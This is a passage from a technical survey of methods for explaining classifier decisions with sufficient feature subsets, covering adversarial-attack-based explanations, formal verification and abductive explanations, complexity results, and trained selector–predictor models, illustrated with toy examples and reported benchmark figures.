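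### Fragile features

Even a perfect attack may find the wrong features, because the features that most easily disturb the model need not be the ones it normally relies on. Suppose the toy classifier had a fifth feature with a weight of 10 and a value of 0 in this input and in all ordinary data. This feature would add nothing to any real score. But an attacker would change it first, so the explainer would fix it first, which would raise the withheld distance from 0.40 to 0.88. Fixing feature 1 instead would raise it only to 0.43.

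Whether that is a mistake depends on the feature. If it is the black area beside a handwritten 1, the absence of a stroke there is real evidence, and the explanation should include it. If it is a quirk of the network that only an attacker would exploit, it does not help the user understand ordinary decisions. The distance is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to distinguish them.

*Explaining Classifiers Using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, 2021) gives two reasons why such quirks are common. Tiny changes to every pixel can add up to a large change in the output, even in a linear classifier. In a deep network, the effect of a change can also grow exponentially from layer to layer, which may explain why altering a single pixel is sometimes enough.

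The ImageNet results fit this worry. On the chosen distance, randomly ordered pixels did better than SHAP and almost three times as well as Fong and Vedaldi's masks, yet they are unlikely to be the better explanation. Random pixels are scattered over the whole photograph, which probably lets an attacker alter every part of it, while a mask confines the attack to one region.

Hsieh and colleagues reply that the regions easiest to attack may still be meaningful, and point to example images. In one, Greedy-AS concentrated on the face of a Maltese dog, while other methods marked scattered pixels. This is encouraging, but it again relies on judging how the explanation looks. They also checked that the explanations depend on what the network has learned. After they randomised its last layer, the new pixel ranking had a correlation of only 0.18 with the old one, compared with 0.30 for plain gradients.

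Greedy-AS did less well in another of their tests, which looked for slightly altered digits, within a distance of 0.1, that would make each method choose different pixels. In the worst case they found, Greedy-AS replaced 61% of its top pixels on average, more than any other method except random choice, while expected gradients replaced 20%. Hsieh and colleagues think the instability comes from the network, since Greedy-AS follows the network's decision boundary closely, and suggest explaining a network that resists attacks better. They may be right, but switching networks, like retraining on inputs with gaps, doesn't help explain a network already in use.

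Some evidence suggests that attacks on more robust networks are easier to interpret. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) attacks two robust image classifiers by changing only a few groups of pixels, and interprets the results as counterfactual explanations. When the attack did not target a particular label, the new label tended to be close in meaning to the original. The evidence consists of a few pictures, and a rival attack on the same networks sometimes succeeded with changes that were meaningless to people.

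In *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) measured how much the choice of test matters for text by comparing the chosen distance with the usual test of removing the important words. For one network trained on Yelp reviews, integrated gradients scored best when words were removed (0.78), but was only slightly better than a random order on the chosen distance (12.4 against 14.2, where lower is better). The method that did best on the chosen distance (8.9) scored only 0.17 when words were removed. That method was itself based on PGD, so it had the same advantage on the chosen distance as Greedy-AS.

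An example from Yin and colleagues explains part of the disagreement. In a review that the model classed as positive, removing the word "hate" made little difference, because that word had not made the review positive. Changing it to something even more negative could reverse the decision, so they count "hate" as important. They advise choosing a method according to which kind of importance one needs. "Hate" matters to someone asking how secure the decision is, but not to someone asking which words were enough for a "positive".

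*Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) also connects feature scores to adversarial examples. It uses sets of features defined by whether any change confined to them can alter the output, regardless of the size of the change. This avoids the preference for fragile features, but showing that no such change exists requires a proof.

### Explaining by the change itself

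A related approach skips the subset and uses the attack itself as the explanation. *EMAP* (Chapman-Rounds, Pazos and colleagues, 2019) and *FIMAP* (Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) look for the smallest change to the whole input that reverses the decision. Each feature's importance is the size of its part in that change, and the sign shows which way the feature would have to move.

In the toy example, when no features are fixed, the smallest change that turns the decision to "no" lowers feature 1 by 0.69, feature 2 by 0.52 and feature 3 by 0.17, a distance of 0.88. This attack changes every feature that has any weight, so it gives the direction to the nearest "no" but doesn't identify {1} or {2, 3} as sufficient.

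Running a new attack for every input would be slow, and many models provide no gradients. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues therefore train two neural networks. The first is trained to imitate the model being explained. The second takes an input and outputs a change to it, and its training rewards changes that reverse the first network's decision and penalises their length. Once both are trained, each explanation takes a single run of the second network.

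They tested this on a random forest that separated two interlocking crescents of points. The explanations pointed in nearly the same direction as LIME's, with an average cosine similarity of 0.936, where 1 means the same direction. LIME took 214 seconds to produce 2,000 explanations, while the trained network took 0.013 seconds, about 16,000 times less. Including the 53.5 seconds of training, the network was about four times faster than LIME for this batch.

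The length of the change is also useful, because a very short one means that the input is close to the decision boundary. To test this, Chapman-Rounds and colleagues placed a small cluster of one class inside the other class's region, where no classifier could be certain. LIME described the general trend there and gave no sign that its explanation was unreliable. EMAP's directions were partly wrong, but the changes were so short that they had to be rescaled to be visible in a plot, so a user would know not to rely on the directions.

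They argue that the change measures importance because the features that contribute most to reversing a decision must also have contributed most to making it. The fifth feature in the modified toy example is a counterexample, since it would account for most of the change even though it had contributed nothing to the score.

In tables that mix numbers and categories, it is also hard to compare a change of age with a change of occupation. FIMAP sets one penalty for changing numbers and another for changing categories, and the balance between them affects which features appear in the explanation. In one example, a random forest predicted that a 36-year-old Black man earned at most $50,000. FIMAP reversed the prediction by changing his race to white, his age to 40.5 and his working week from 40 hours to 42.7. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues conclude that changing his race was sufficient to reverse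 the prediction, but the example doesn't establish that because his age and hours changed too. An auditor would need to change only his race and run the original forest again, because FIMAP's imitation of the forest agreed with it only 88% of the time on this dataset.

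## Proving that no attack exists

When an attack on the withheld features fails, a better attack might still succeed. A verifier takes a network and a range of allowed inputs, and can either find an input in that range that changes the decision or prove that none exists. If it proves that none exists with a subset of features fixed at their actual values, the subset has worst-case sufficiency, and no attack within that range can change the decision.

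### How a verifier reaches a proof

The simplest verifiers calculate with intervals. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small network with three inputs, whose values are 0, 1 and 1. The network scores 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2, so it outputs class 2. To test whether features 2 and 3 are sufficient, the verifier holds both at 1 and lets feature 1 take any value from 0 to 1. One neuron adds 2 times feature 1, 2 times feature 2 and 1 times feature 3, so its value lies between 3 and 5. The verifier calculates intervals for the other neurons in the same way, layer by layer. The final score for class 1 lies between 15 and 22, and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55. These intervals don't overlap, so this one calculation proves that none of the infinitely many values of feature 1 from 0 to 1 can change the decision.

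Intervals can be too wide, however. Suppose two neurons both equal x, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0, but if x can be anything from 0 to 1, the interval method gives a range from −1 to 1 because it treats the two neurons as if they could vary independently. A verifier of this kind can therefore fail to prove that no attack exists even when none does, although any proof it gives is correct.

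A complete verifier avoids this by splitting the problem into cases. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. Once we fix which units are on (passing their value through) and which are off (outputting 0), the network is linear and its worst case is easy to compute. The verifier rules out these on/off patterns, many at a time, until it finds a counterexample or has no patterns left. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, so in practice the verifier can run out of time before either happens.

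### Abductive explanations

An abductive explanation is a subset-minimal set of features that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. Abduction is reasoning from an observation, here the decision, back to facts that would explain it. The older name, prime implicant, comes from Boolean logic, where it means a condition that makes a formula true but would no longer do so if any part were removed.

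The original definition of an abductive explanation, which *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) still uses, lets each withheld feature take any of its possible values. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) limits the definition to inputs within a chosen distance of the real one. Its example classifier outputs 1 when x₁ is between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃. The input is (1, 1, 1). If the features can take any value, the only abductive explanation contains all three, since any one of them could change the decision. If the changes can total at most 1, feature 1 alone is enough, because x₂ + x₃ can then reach only 3, while 4x₁ is 4.

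The limit on distance has a practical benefit too. Researchers had already built many verifiers to check whether small changes can alter a network's decision, and with this definition the same programs can be used to find explanations. The standard method is the deletion algorithm:

1. Start with every feature fixed at its actual value.
2. Free one feature and ask the verifier whether the decision can now change.
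3. If it can, fix the feature again. If it cannot, leave the feature free.
4. Repeat for each remaining feature. The features still fixed at the end are the explanation.

In the toy example, the classifier's score is 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 1x₃ + 0x₄ − 3, and it answers "yes" when the score is 0.5 or more. Each feature starts at 1 and may change by up to 1.

| Feature tested | Features free during the test | Lowest possible score | Result |
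|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | stays free |
| 2 | 1, 2 | −2 | fixed again |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 0 | fixed again |
| 4 | 1, 4 | 1 | stays free |

The result is {2, 3}. It is subset-minimal, because a feature that could not be freed earlier can't be freed later, when more of the others are free. But it is not the smallest sufficient set, since {1} is also sufficient. The algorithm freed feature 1 at the first step, when features 2 and 3 were still fixed, and it never fixes a freed feature again. If it tries the features in the order 4, 3, 2, 1, it returns {1}.

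If the verifier runs out of time on a feature, Huang and Marques-Silva keep that feature fixed. The final set is still guaranteed to be sufficient, but it may include unnecessary features. They ran the algorithm on 45 networks designed for aircraft collision avoidance, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units, and allowed up to 80 minutes per call. Earlier methods, which used the original definition, could handle about 20 units. According to *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), finding an explanation of this kind is only as hard as checking a network's robustness once for each feature, so any improvement in verifiers also makes explanations faster to find.

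### Better orders and fewer calls

A handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 pixels, so the deletion algorithm needs 784 calls to the verifier. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that makes fewer calls and returns a smaller explanation.

Choosing the order of the features more carefully gives smaller subsets. For each feature, the method computes how low the score of the predicted class could fall if only that feature changed. It then tries to free the features one at a time, starting with the one that could lower the score least. In the toy example, the lowest scores are 1, 2, 4 and 5 for features 1 to 4, so the order is 4, 3, 2, 1 and the result is {1}. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic sign photographs, the new order made the explanations 38% smaller.

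To save time, the method tries to free half of the features at once, and splits a batch in two only if the verifier finds a counterexample. Two calls are enough if none of the 784 pixels matters, but if all of them matter, every batch fails and the method makes more calls than it would testing pixels one at a time. It finds the same subset that the deletion algorithm would if it tested features in the same order. The method also checks the most likely rival classes first, since a counterexample usually involves one of those and ends the test early. On MNIST, the explanations took 90% less time.

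The other way to save calls is QuickXplain, an algorithm from 2004 for finding the cause of a conflict among many constraints. Both teams adapted it. It fixes half of the features and asks what else is needed from the other half, then fixes only what was needed and asks the same about the first half. On the toy, it goes like this:

1. With nothing fixed, the decision can change, so at least one feature is needed.
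2. With features 1 and 2 fixed, the decision can't change, so features 3 and 4 are both unnecessary.
3. With only feature 1 fixed, it still can't change, so feature 2 is unnecessary too.

Only feature 1 remains, and step 1 showed that the empty set fails, so {1} is the answer after three calls instead of four. The saving is greatest when the explanation is much smaller than the input. Huang and Marques-Silva found that with only five inputs, QuickXplain would have needed more calls than the deletion algorithm. Wu and colleagues report that QuickXplain tends to find smaller subsets than their batch method but takes longer.

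*FAME* (2026) uses bounds on the whole network to free features together instead of testing them one at a time. The resulting explanation may be larger than necessary, so the method also uses an attack to measure how far it could be from a subset-minimal one. Its explanations were smaller and faster to compute than those of Wu and colleagues.

### How hard the smallest subset is to find

All these algorithms settle for a subset-minimal set. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* proves how much harder it is to find the smallest one for a ReLU network, and the answer depends on the kind of sufficiency:

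- For baseline sufficiency, the problem is NP-complete. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete ones are the hardest of these. Checking a subset takes one run of the model, so the difficulty lies entirely in the number of subsets.
- For worst-case sufficiency, it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Checking even one subset now means ruling out every possible attack, which is a hard problem in itself. Even a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step would still face an NP-hard search.
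- For sampled sufficiency, it is NPᴾᴾ-hard. Checking a subset now means working out what share of all the possible fills keep the decision, which is a counting problem and generally harder than finding one counterexample.

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't make the problem much easier. With n features, it is NP-hard to guarantee a subset within a factor of slightly less than n of the smallest, for both baseline and sampled sufficiency. Returning the whole input already achieves a factor of n whenever at least one feature is needed, so almost no useful guarantee is left. For worst-case sufficiency, the same holds for factors slightly below √n, which is 28 for an MNIST digit. These theorems concern the hardest networks and inputs. They mean we shouldn't expect a fast method that always does well, but they don't show that a heuristic will do badly on a particular photograph.

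Simpler models are easier to explain, though not always easy. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, collect what other researchers have proved. Combined with the results above, they give this picture:

| Model | Smallest subset, worst-case | Subset-minimal set, worst-case | Smallest subset, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | one hard verifier call per feature | NPᴾᴾ-hard |
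| Decision tree | NP-hard | fast | no fast method unless P = NP |
| Linear model | fast | fast | no fast exact method unless counting problems are easy |

Sampled sufficiency is hard even for linear models, but it can make explanations far shorter. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a linear model with 1,000 features, each 0 or 1. The first has weight 1,000, the others have weight 1, and the model outputs "yes" when the total reaches 1,250. If every feature equals 1, guaranteeing a "yes" requires fixing the first feature and 250 others. If the rest are filled in at random, fixing the first feature alone gives a "yes" more than 99.9999% of the time, because about 500 of the other 999 will equal 1.

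They also found a way around the hardness for linear models. The problem is hard when a subset's probability is so close to the threshold that sampling can't tell which side it is on. Their algorithm makes this unlikely by picking a threshold at random from a narrow band around the requested one. They point out that a bank customer who asks for an explanation that holds for 95% of similar applicants won't mind one that holds for 94.9997%. The algorithm then sorts the features by how much they support the decision and uses binary search to find how many to keep.

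*Unifying Formal Explanations*, by Bassan and colleagues, extends the analysis to explanations of a model's behaviour in general. The averaged measure described earlier never falls when features are added and, if the features are independent, each feature's contribution grows as others are added. These two properties let a greedy search find a subset within a fixed factor of the smallest size, even for neural networks, if the inputs come from a fixed dataset. Explanations of a single decision don't have both properties, so no fast search can offer the same guarantee for them.

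### Verifying a smaller network

Each call to a verifier is slow, so Bassan, Elboher and colleagues shrink the network first. Their method merges neurons that behave alike over the range being checked and adds a margin of error to cover the differences between them. For each class, the merged network outputs an interval that always contains the original network's score. A subset that is sufficient for the merged network is therefore sufficient for the original.

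A set of features can be sufficient for the original network but not for the merged one. In the paper's example, feature 3 alone is sufficient for the original network. After three neurons are merged into one, the interval for class 1 runs from 4 to 28 and the interval for class 2 from 17 to 59. They overlap, so the proof fails. The method then runs the original network on the input that seemed to change the decision. If the decision changes there too, feature 3 isn't sufficient. Here it doesn't, so the method splits off one of the merged neurons and tries again. The intervals, now 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, no longer overlap, so the proof succeeds with a network that is still smaller than the original.

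Bassan and colleagues compared this with the ordinary deletion algorithm on three sets of images. The last two columns show how many features were still in the explanation, on average, when they stopped both methods after 100 seconds for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for GTSRB:

| Images | Average time, original network | Average time, merged network | Features left, original | Features left, merged |
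|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

Both methods would arrive at the same subset with unlimited time, so the faster method's explanations are smaller because of its speed. Even so, one traffic sign took almost three hours, and 204 pixels are about a quarter of a digit image.

They also used the verifier to check subsets from the two best-known heuristic methods, Anchors and SIS. It confirmed 25% of the Anchors subsets and 22% of the SIS subsets on MNIST, 3% and 0% on CIFAR-10, and 17% and 6% on GTSRB. In the comparison of fill-in rules described earlier, about 98% of both methods' subsets survived an attack on MNIST. The experiments used different networks, so the attack's weakness may not explain the whole gap. Neither heuristic was designed to guarantee worst-case sufficiency.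 Still, the gap is a strong reason not to describe a subset as guaranteed just because it survived a short attack.

### Networks that add up single features

Another approach is to choose a model that is easier to verify. A neural additive model runs each feature through its own small network and adds up the outputs, so each feature's effect can be studied separately. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding the smallest sufficient subset is feasible for these models.

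The toy classifier is additive, so it can illustrate the method. If each feature may change by up to 1, features 1 to 4 can lower the score by at most 4, 3, 1 and 0, respectively. The full score of 5 is 4.5 above the threshold. Freeing features 4, 3 and 2 can lower the score by at most 4, which doesn't change the decision, but freeing feature 1 as well could lower it by 8, which does. The smallest sufficient subset is therefore {1}. No other choice of fixed features could give a smaller one, because replacing a fixed feature with one that can lower the score more never makes a sufficient subset insufficient.

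In a real additive model, each feature's effect is a curve, and the verifier has to find its lowest point. It narrows down each minimum only until the order of the features is clear. A binary search over the sorted list then finds how many to keep, so the number of calls on the full model grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Bassan and colleagues compared this with the deletion algorithm on three tables of data, using either the original order of the features or an order based on sensitivity:

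| Data | Smallest subset: size, time | Deletion, original order | Deletion, sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0, 36 s | 16.6, 635 s | 16.3, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8, 133 s | 12.4, 474 s | 3.8, 408 s |
| Home loans (HELOC) | 5.6, 318 s | 15.6, 146 s | 9.5, 250 s |

On home loans, the new method was slower than both versions of the deletion algorithm, but it cut the explanation from 9–16 features to fewer than 6. On the credit data, a good feature order alone made the explanation almost as small.

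They then replaced each call to the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took 5 to 7 seconds and gave even smaller subsets, but the verifier could confirm only 31% of them on the credit data and 25% on home loans. People usually interpret additive models by plotting each feature's curve from samples, and these results suggest that such plots can miss important dips.

An additive model can't represent features that count only in combination. For example, it can't represent a classifier that awards points only when features 1 and 2 are both present. A bank that hasn't yet chosen a model might accept this limitation, but the approach doesn't help with a model already in use unless that model is additive.

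### Searching with a logic solver

*MiSS* uses logic to search for the subset and sampling to test each candidate. It divides a three-dimensional point cloud into 16 or 40 parts and tests each part on its own. A solver then proposes sets of parts to test, following rules that accumulate during the search. When a set fails, a new rule excludes it and all its subsets. When a set passes, the solver proposes only sets with fewer parts. Among the sets still allowed, it prioritises small ones whose parts did well in earlier tests. If the rules exclude every remaining set, the smallest passing set found is the smallest there is.

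That conclusion assumes that adding parts never makes the decision less likely. In the second toy example, adding feature 2 to feature 1 reduced the share of random fills classified "yes" from 75% to 50%. At a threshold of 70%, the pair fails, which would rule out feature 1 even though it passes on its own. *MiSS* would avoid this mistake here because it tests single parts first, but could still make it with larger sets.

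On ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects, the subsets *MiSS* found for the PointMLP classifier kept the decision for 87% of random fills, against 59% for Anchors. *MiSS* took 39 seconds on average, compared with 53 for Anchors. On ShapeNet, a second collection, the difference was small (95% against 94%) and *MiSS* was slower. Stopping at the first set that passed reduced the time to 23 seconds on ModelNet40 and 4 on ShapeNet, with almost no change in how often the decision held. Continuing to search for a smaller set therefore did little to make the decision hold more often, though a shorter explanation may itself justify the extra time.

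### Scoring features with verified bounds

A verifier's bounds can also be used to rank features, as in EVA, the method introduced in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022). EVA is based on the adversarial overlap, the most by which any rival class could outscore the predicted class when the input varies within the allowed range. The exact value is too hard to compute, so EVA uses an upper bound, which is the verifier's highest upper bound on any rival's score minus its lower bound on the predicted class's score. If the result is negative, no attack within that range can succeed. EVA measures a feature's importance by how much this result falls when the feature is held fixed.

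For the toy example, the overlap can be taken as 0.5 minus the lowest possible score. When all features are free to change by up to 1, the overlap is 3.5. Fixing feature 1 lowers the overlap to −0.5, so feature 1 has an importance of 4. The negative overlap also proves that {1} is sufficient. The other features have importances of 3, 1 and 0.

EVA is fast because it needs no attacks. It explained 500 MNIST digits in 1.3 seconds, whereas Greedy-AS, the attack-based method of Hsieh and colleagues, took 335 seconds. EVA also did much better when pixels were removed or restored in order of importance. Greedy-AS scored slightly better on a test of resistance to attack (0.061 against 0.069, lower is better), but that test used the same kind of attack that Greedy-AS uses to choose its pixels.

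EVA guarantees that every change in the range is taken into account, but its importance scores are not exact. Each score is the difference between two upper bounds, which can be larger or smaller than the true value, so the quality of the scores depends on how tight the bounds are. With plain intervals on MNIST, the average overlap was 4.58 and the deletion score was 0.148, where lower is better for both. Combining three bounding methods reduced them to 1.55 and 0.089. For the much larger networks used on ImageNet, Fel and colleagues estimate the bounds at a late layer by sampling and verify only the layers after it, which gives up that guarantee.

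### What the proof covers

Scale is still the main obstacle. The method of De Palma and colleagues, described earlier, can be used on networks with hundreds of thousands of units, but on one of these the verifier left hundreds of pixels per image unresolved. De Palma and colleagues therefore propose a new definition of an explanation, with two levels. The upper level contains the features for which an attack succeeded, and the lower level contains those that neither an attack nor a proof could settle. This separates the features that certainly matter from those included only because the verification was inconclusive. The method covers only ReLU networks, and most of the networks it handles were trained in a special way that makes them easier to verify. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* adds that even complete verifiers work with rounding tolerances and time limits.

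Choosing the range also involves a trade-off. Proofs take longer over a wide range, but over a narrow one even the empty set may pass, as it did in the comparison of fill-in rules. Such a proof shows that the decision is stable within that range, but it doesn't explain the decision to a loan applicant.

Unnatural inputs are another problem for verifiers. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) points out that these tools normally treat every combination of values as possible, including combinations that never occur. Suppose the toy's features are all 0 or 1, and no real applicant has a 0 for both feature 1 and feature 2. Feature 3 alone then guarantees a "yes" for every real applicant, because its 1 point plus at least 3 from the others reaches the threshold. A verifier without this constraint will reject {3} because of an applicant who can't exist, and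 return {1} or {2, 3} instead.

Despite this error, the subset is still sufficient, because a proof that covers impossible inputs also covers the possible ones. But the subset may contain features that are needed only because of the impossible inputs. For a table of loan applications, one can often list the impossible combinations, such as an applicant aged 20 with 30 years of employment, and give them to the verifier as constraints. Nobody has a comparable list of rules for what looks natural in a photograph.

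## Training a model to output its evidence

Searching for a subset starts over for every new input. SIS takes over four minutes for one ImageNet photograph, and a proof can take hours. The alternative is to train a neural network to output a subset for any input in a single run. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) calls the results "amortized explanations" because the computation used in training is spread over all the explanations that follow.

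A network trained to output evidence can explain an existing classifier without changing it, or it can be a new classifier that outputs its evidence along with its decisions.

### Explaining an existing model

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, which trains two networks to explain an existing model. The selector reads the whole input and chooses k features. The predictor receives only those features, with the rest set to zero, and learns to reproduce the model's output. Training the two networks together teaches the selector to choose features from which the predictor can recover that output.

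L2X formally aims to maximise I(X_S; Y), the mutual information between the selected features and the existing model's output. Computing this would require the probability of each output given only part of the input, which most models can't supply. L2X instead uses the predictor's estimate Q and maximises the average of log Q(Y | X_S). Apart from a constant, this average never exceeds the mutual information, and it equals it when Q is exactly right.

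For a single input, the best choice is the k features that make the model's output least surprising. In the toy example, if every combination of 0s and 1s is equally likely, knowing that feature 1 equals 1 makes "yes" certain, leaving 0 bits of surprise. Feature 2 or 3 alone leaves 0.42 bits, and feature 4 leaves 0.68. With k = 1, L2X should therefore choose feature 1. With k = 2, {1, 4} leaves as little surprise as {1, 2}, because feature 1 alone makes "yes" certain. The user sets one k for all inputs, so some explanations will include irrelevant features and others will be too short.

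To test L2X, Chen and colleagues kept ten words of each IMDB film review, replaced the others with zeros and ran the original classifier again. It made the same decision for 90.8% of the reviews. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the classifier 84.4% of the time. For a network that tells handwritten 3s from 8s, keeping four of the 49 patches in each image preserved 95.8% of the decisions. Rerunning the original classifiers on the reduced inputs gives direct evidence of baseline sufficiency, at least on average. L2X was also much faster than LIME and SHAP at explaining 10,000 inputs, even including its training time.

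### Letting gradients pass through a choice

Training by gradient requires that a small change in the selector cause a small change in the result. But a feature is either in the subset or not, so the result jumps or stays the same. L2X avoids this with a method called the Gumbel-softmax trick:

1. The selector gives each feature a probability.
2. The method adds random noise to the logarithm of each probability. The noise follows a distribution for which taking the feature with the highest total would amount to drawing a feature with those probabilities.
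3. Instead of taking the highest, it divides the totals by a number τ, the temperature, and converts them into shares that add up to 1.
4. It repeats this k times and gives each feature its largest share as its mask value.

Suppose the selector gives the toy's features probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the noise is 0.2, 0.9, −0.3 and 0.5. At temperature τ = 1, the shares are 0.50, 0.34, 0.05 and 0.11. At τ = 0.1, they are 0.98, 0.02, 0 and 0, which almost selects feature 1 alone. A higher temperature gives smoother gradients but approximates the discrete choice less closely. After training, L2X drops the noise and takes the k features with the highest weights.

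### Adding a price for information

VIBI, the method of Bang and colleagues, uses the same two networks and the same sampling, but adds the information bottleneck. Let x be the input, y the existing model's output, and t the input with everything except the k selected chunks set to zero. A chunk can be a word, a sentence or a patch of pixels. VIBI tries to maximise

I(t; y) − β·I(x; t)

Neither term is practical to compute, so it trains on a lower limit:

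the average of log q(y | t) − β·KL(p(z | x), r(z))

Here q is the predictor, p(z | x) is the selector's distribution over possible selections z, and r(z) is a reference distribution chosen in advance. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these two distributions. k is the number of chunks in the explanation, and β controls how strongly training discourages selections that depart from the reference. When β = 0, VIBI becomes L2X.

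The information term was originally meant to favor "great, thought-provoking" over "great, great". But the penalty in the trainable version depends only on the selection probabilities, not on the words selected. It doesn't measure repetition directly, so this approximation may no longer favor the less repetitive selection.

Bang and colleagues tested how well the predictor could reproduce the existing model's decisions, first with the soft masks used in training and then with every unselected chunk set to exactly zero:

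| Data and selection | L2X, soft mask | VIBI, soft mask | L2X, hard mask | VIBI, hard mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, 5 words | 73.8% | 74.4% | 63.8% | 65.7% |
| IMDB, 3 groups of 5 words | 83.3% | 83.5% | 69.4% | 66.0% |
| MNIST, 4 large patches | 95.3% | 94.8% | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| MNIST, 10 large patches | 96.5% | 96.7% | 83.5% | 93.3% |

A soft mask leaves small non-zero values in the unselected chunks, and the predictor had evidently learned to use them. With hard masks, the compression term helped considerably on digits but made little consistent difference on reviews. Both scores measure the output of the predictor, not the model being explained, so neither shows that a subset is sufficient for that model. Showing this would require running the model itself on the masked input, as Chen and colleagues did.

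In a separate test, people saw five words from each review and guessed the model's decision, with "neutral" as a third option. They matched the model 44.7% of the time with VIBI's words and 35.6% with L2X's. Chen and colleagues reported a much higher 84.4%, but their test used ten words and a different classifier.

In the most practical use that Bang and colleagues report, they applied VIBI to a network that predicts which T-cell receptors, proteins on immune cells, bind to which fragments of other proteins. The network found 79% of the true pairs in the database that supplied its training data but only 40% in another database. VIBI marked the parts of each receptor that mattered to the prediction. When a new receptor had the same marked parts, in the same positions, as a known receptor for the same fragment, the network was significantly more likely to recognise the pair. Bang and colleagues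 suggest trusting a positive prediction when there is such a match. The match may partly show that the new receptor resembles one from the training data, which comparing the sequences directly could also reveal.

Researchers still commonly train a stand-in model when gradients can't pass through the existing one. *TEFM* (2026), a method for structured data, trains a small classifier to mimic a fine-tuned language model, then uses the classifier to learn which 5–30% of the features to keep.

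### Deciding from the selection alone

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, had already used a selector and a predictor for a different purpose. In their design there is no existing model to imitate. The predictor learns the task itself, and its output from the selected words is the final decision. For each beer review, training minimises

(predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁·(words selected) + λ₂·(switches)

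A switch is a point where the text changes from selected to unselected or back. Three consecutive words in the middle of a review cause two switches, while three scattered words cause six, so the last term favours phrases. The method predates the Gumbel-softmax trick. It samples a few selections, computes the total loss for each, and adjusts the selector to make those with lower loss more likely. This doesn't require a gradient through the choice, but the gradient estimates are noisy.

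Lei and colleagues checked whether the selected words fell inside sentences that people had marked as describing the relevant aspect of the beer. Of the words selected for appearance, which made up 14% of the text, 96.3% did. The figures were 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate, with 7% of the text selected for each. An attention model, which learns a weight for each word, reached 80.6% for appearance, 88.4% for smell and 65.3% for palate. The ratings of different aspects tended to rise and fall together, so Lei and colleagues first removed many of the reviews in which they did. Otherwise, words about appearance could have helped to predict the rating for smell.

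Agreement with people's markings measures plausibility. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts cancer from the hospital's name on a radiology report. People would never mark that name as evidence, but an explanation that includes it is accurate and shows them that they shouldn't rely on the prediction.

The predictor receives only the selected words, so they are sufficient for its decision when zeros replace the other words. But the selector receives the whole input, and *Have We Learned to Explain?* warns that a learned selector's choice of words can encode the answer.

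Select-then-predict models are also hard to train. The selector learns from the predictor's success, but the predictor can learn only from what the selector gives it. Dai and Goebel call this a "chicken and egg" problem and show that it is worse for small networks. Their models use a hard mask when computing the output and the soft one only when computing gradients, which closes the leak that VIBI had. To help a small model, they also train it to match the selections and predictions of a larger select-then-predict model, the teacher. The table gives the accuracy of each version:

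| Data and share kept | Network | Whole input | Own selection | With a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 15% | Base | 98.4% | 96.4% | |
| | Small | 98.1% | 88.9% | 96.8% |
| | Tiny | 96.8% | 79.7% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 15% | Base | 94.7% | 83.0% | |
| | Small | 94.4% | 77.9% | 84.5% |
| | Tiny | 90.3% | 64.5% | 77.7% |
| IMDB, 10% | Base | 91.4% | 91.2% | |
| | Small | 88.9% | 88.1% | 90.6% |
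| | Mini | 87.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |

(CIFAR-100 here has 20 broad classes of object instead of the usual 100.)

The tiny network recovered most of its lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 while keeping only 15% of the image. Most of the loss therefore came from the difficulty of training, not from a lack of evidence in so few patches. On CIFAR-100, even the largest network lost almost 12 points, so the limit on how much of the image is kept may be the problem there.

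In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) avoid this loss by letting the classifier decide from the complete text. The same network outputs a mask for each class. During training, they run the masked text through the network again to adjust the mask, but they don't train the classifier to do better on masked texts. On film reviews, the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.975, compared with 0.93 to 0.955 for earlier select-then-predict models. An ordinary classifier scored 0.965, a difference they attribute to chance.

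Its selections were less consistent. Keeping only the highest-scoring words raised the average probability of the correct class by 0.029 on film reviews, as much as the best search method did. On abstracts of biology papers, it lowered the probability by 0.088, while the search method raised it by 0.012. Brinner and Zarrieß note that scattered single words do best on this measure, whereas their masks favour long phrases. The classifier has also never learned to handle texts with gaps, so the out-of-distribution problem remains.

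### Sufficient subset training

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* takes the opposite approach to gaps. Its method, sufficient subset training, produces a network that decides from the complete input, names a subset, and learns to make the same decision when the other features change. One training step works like this:

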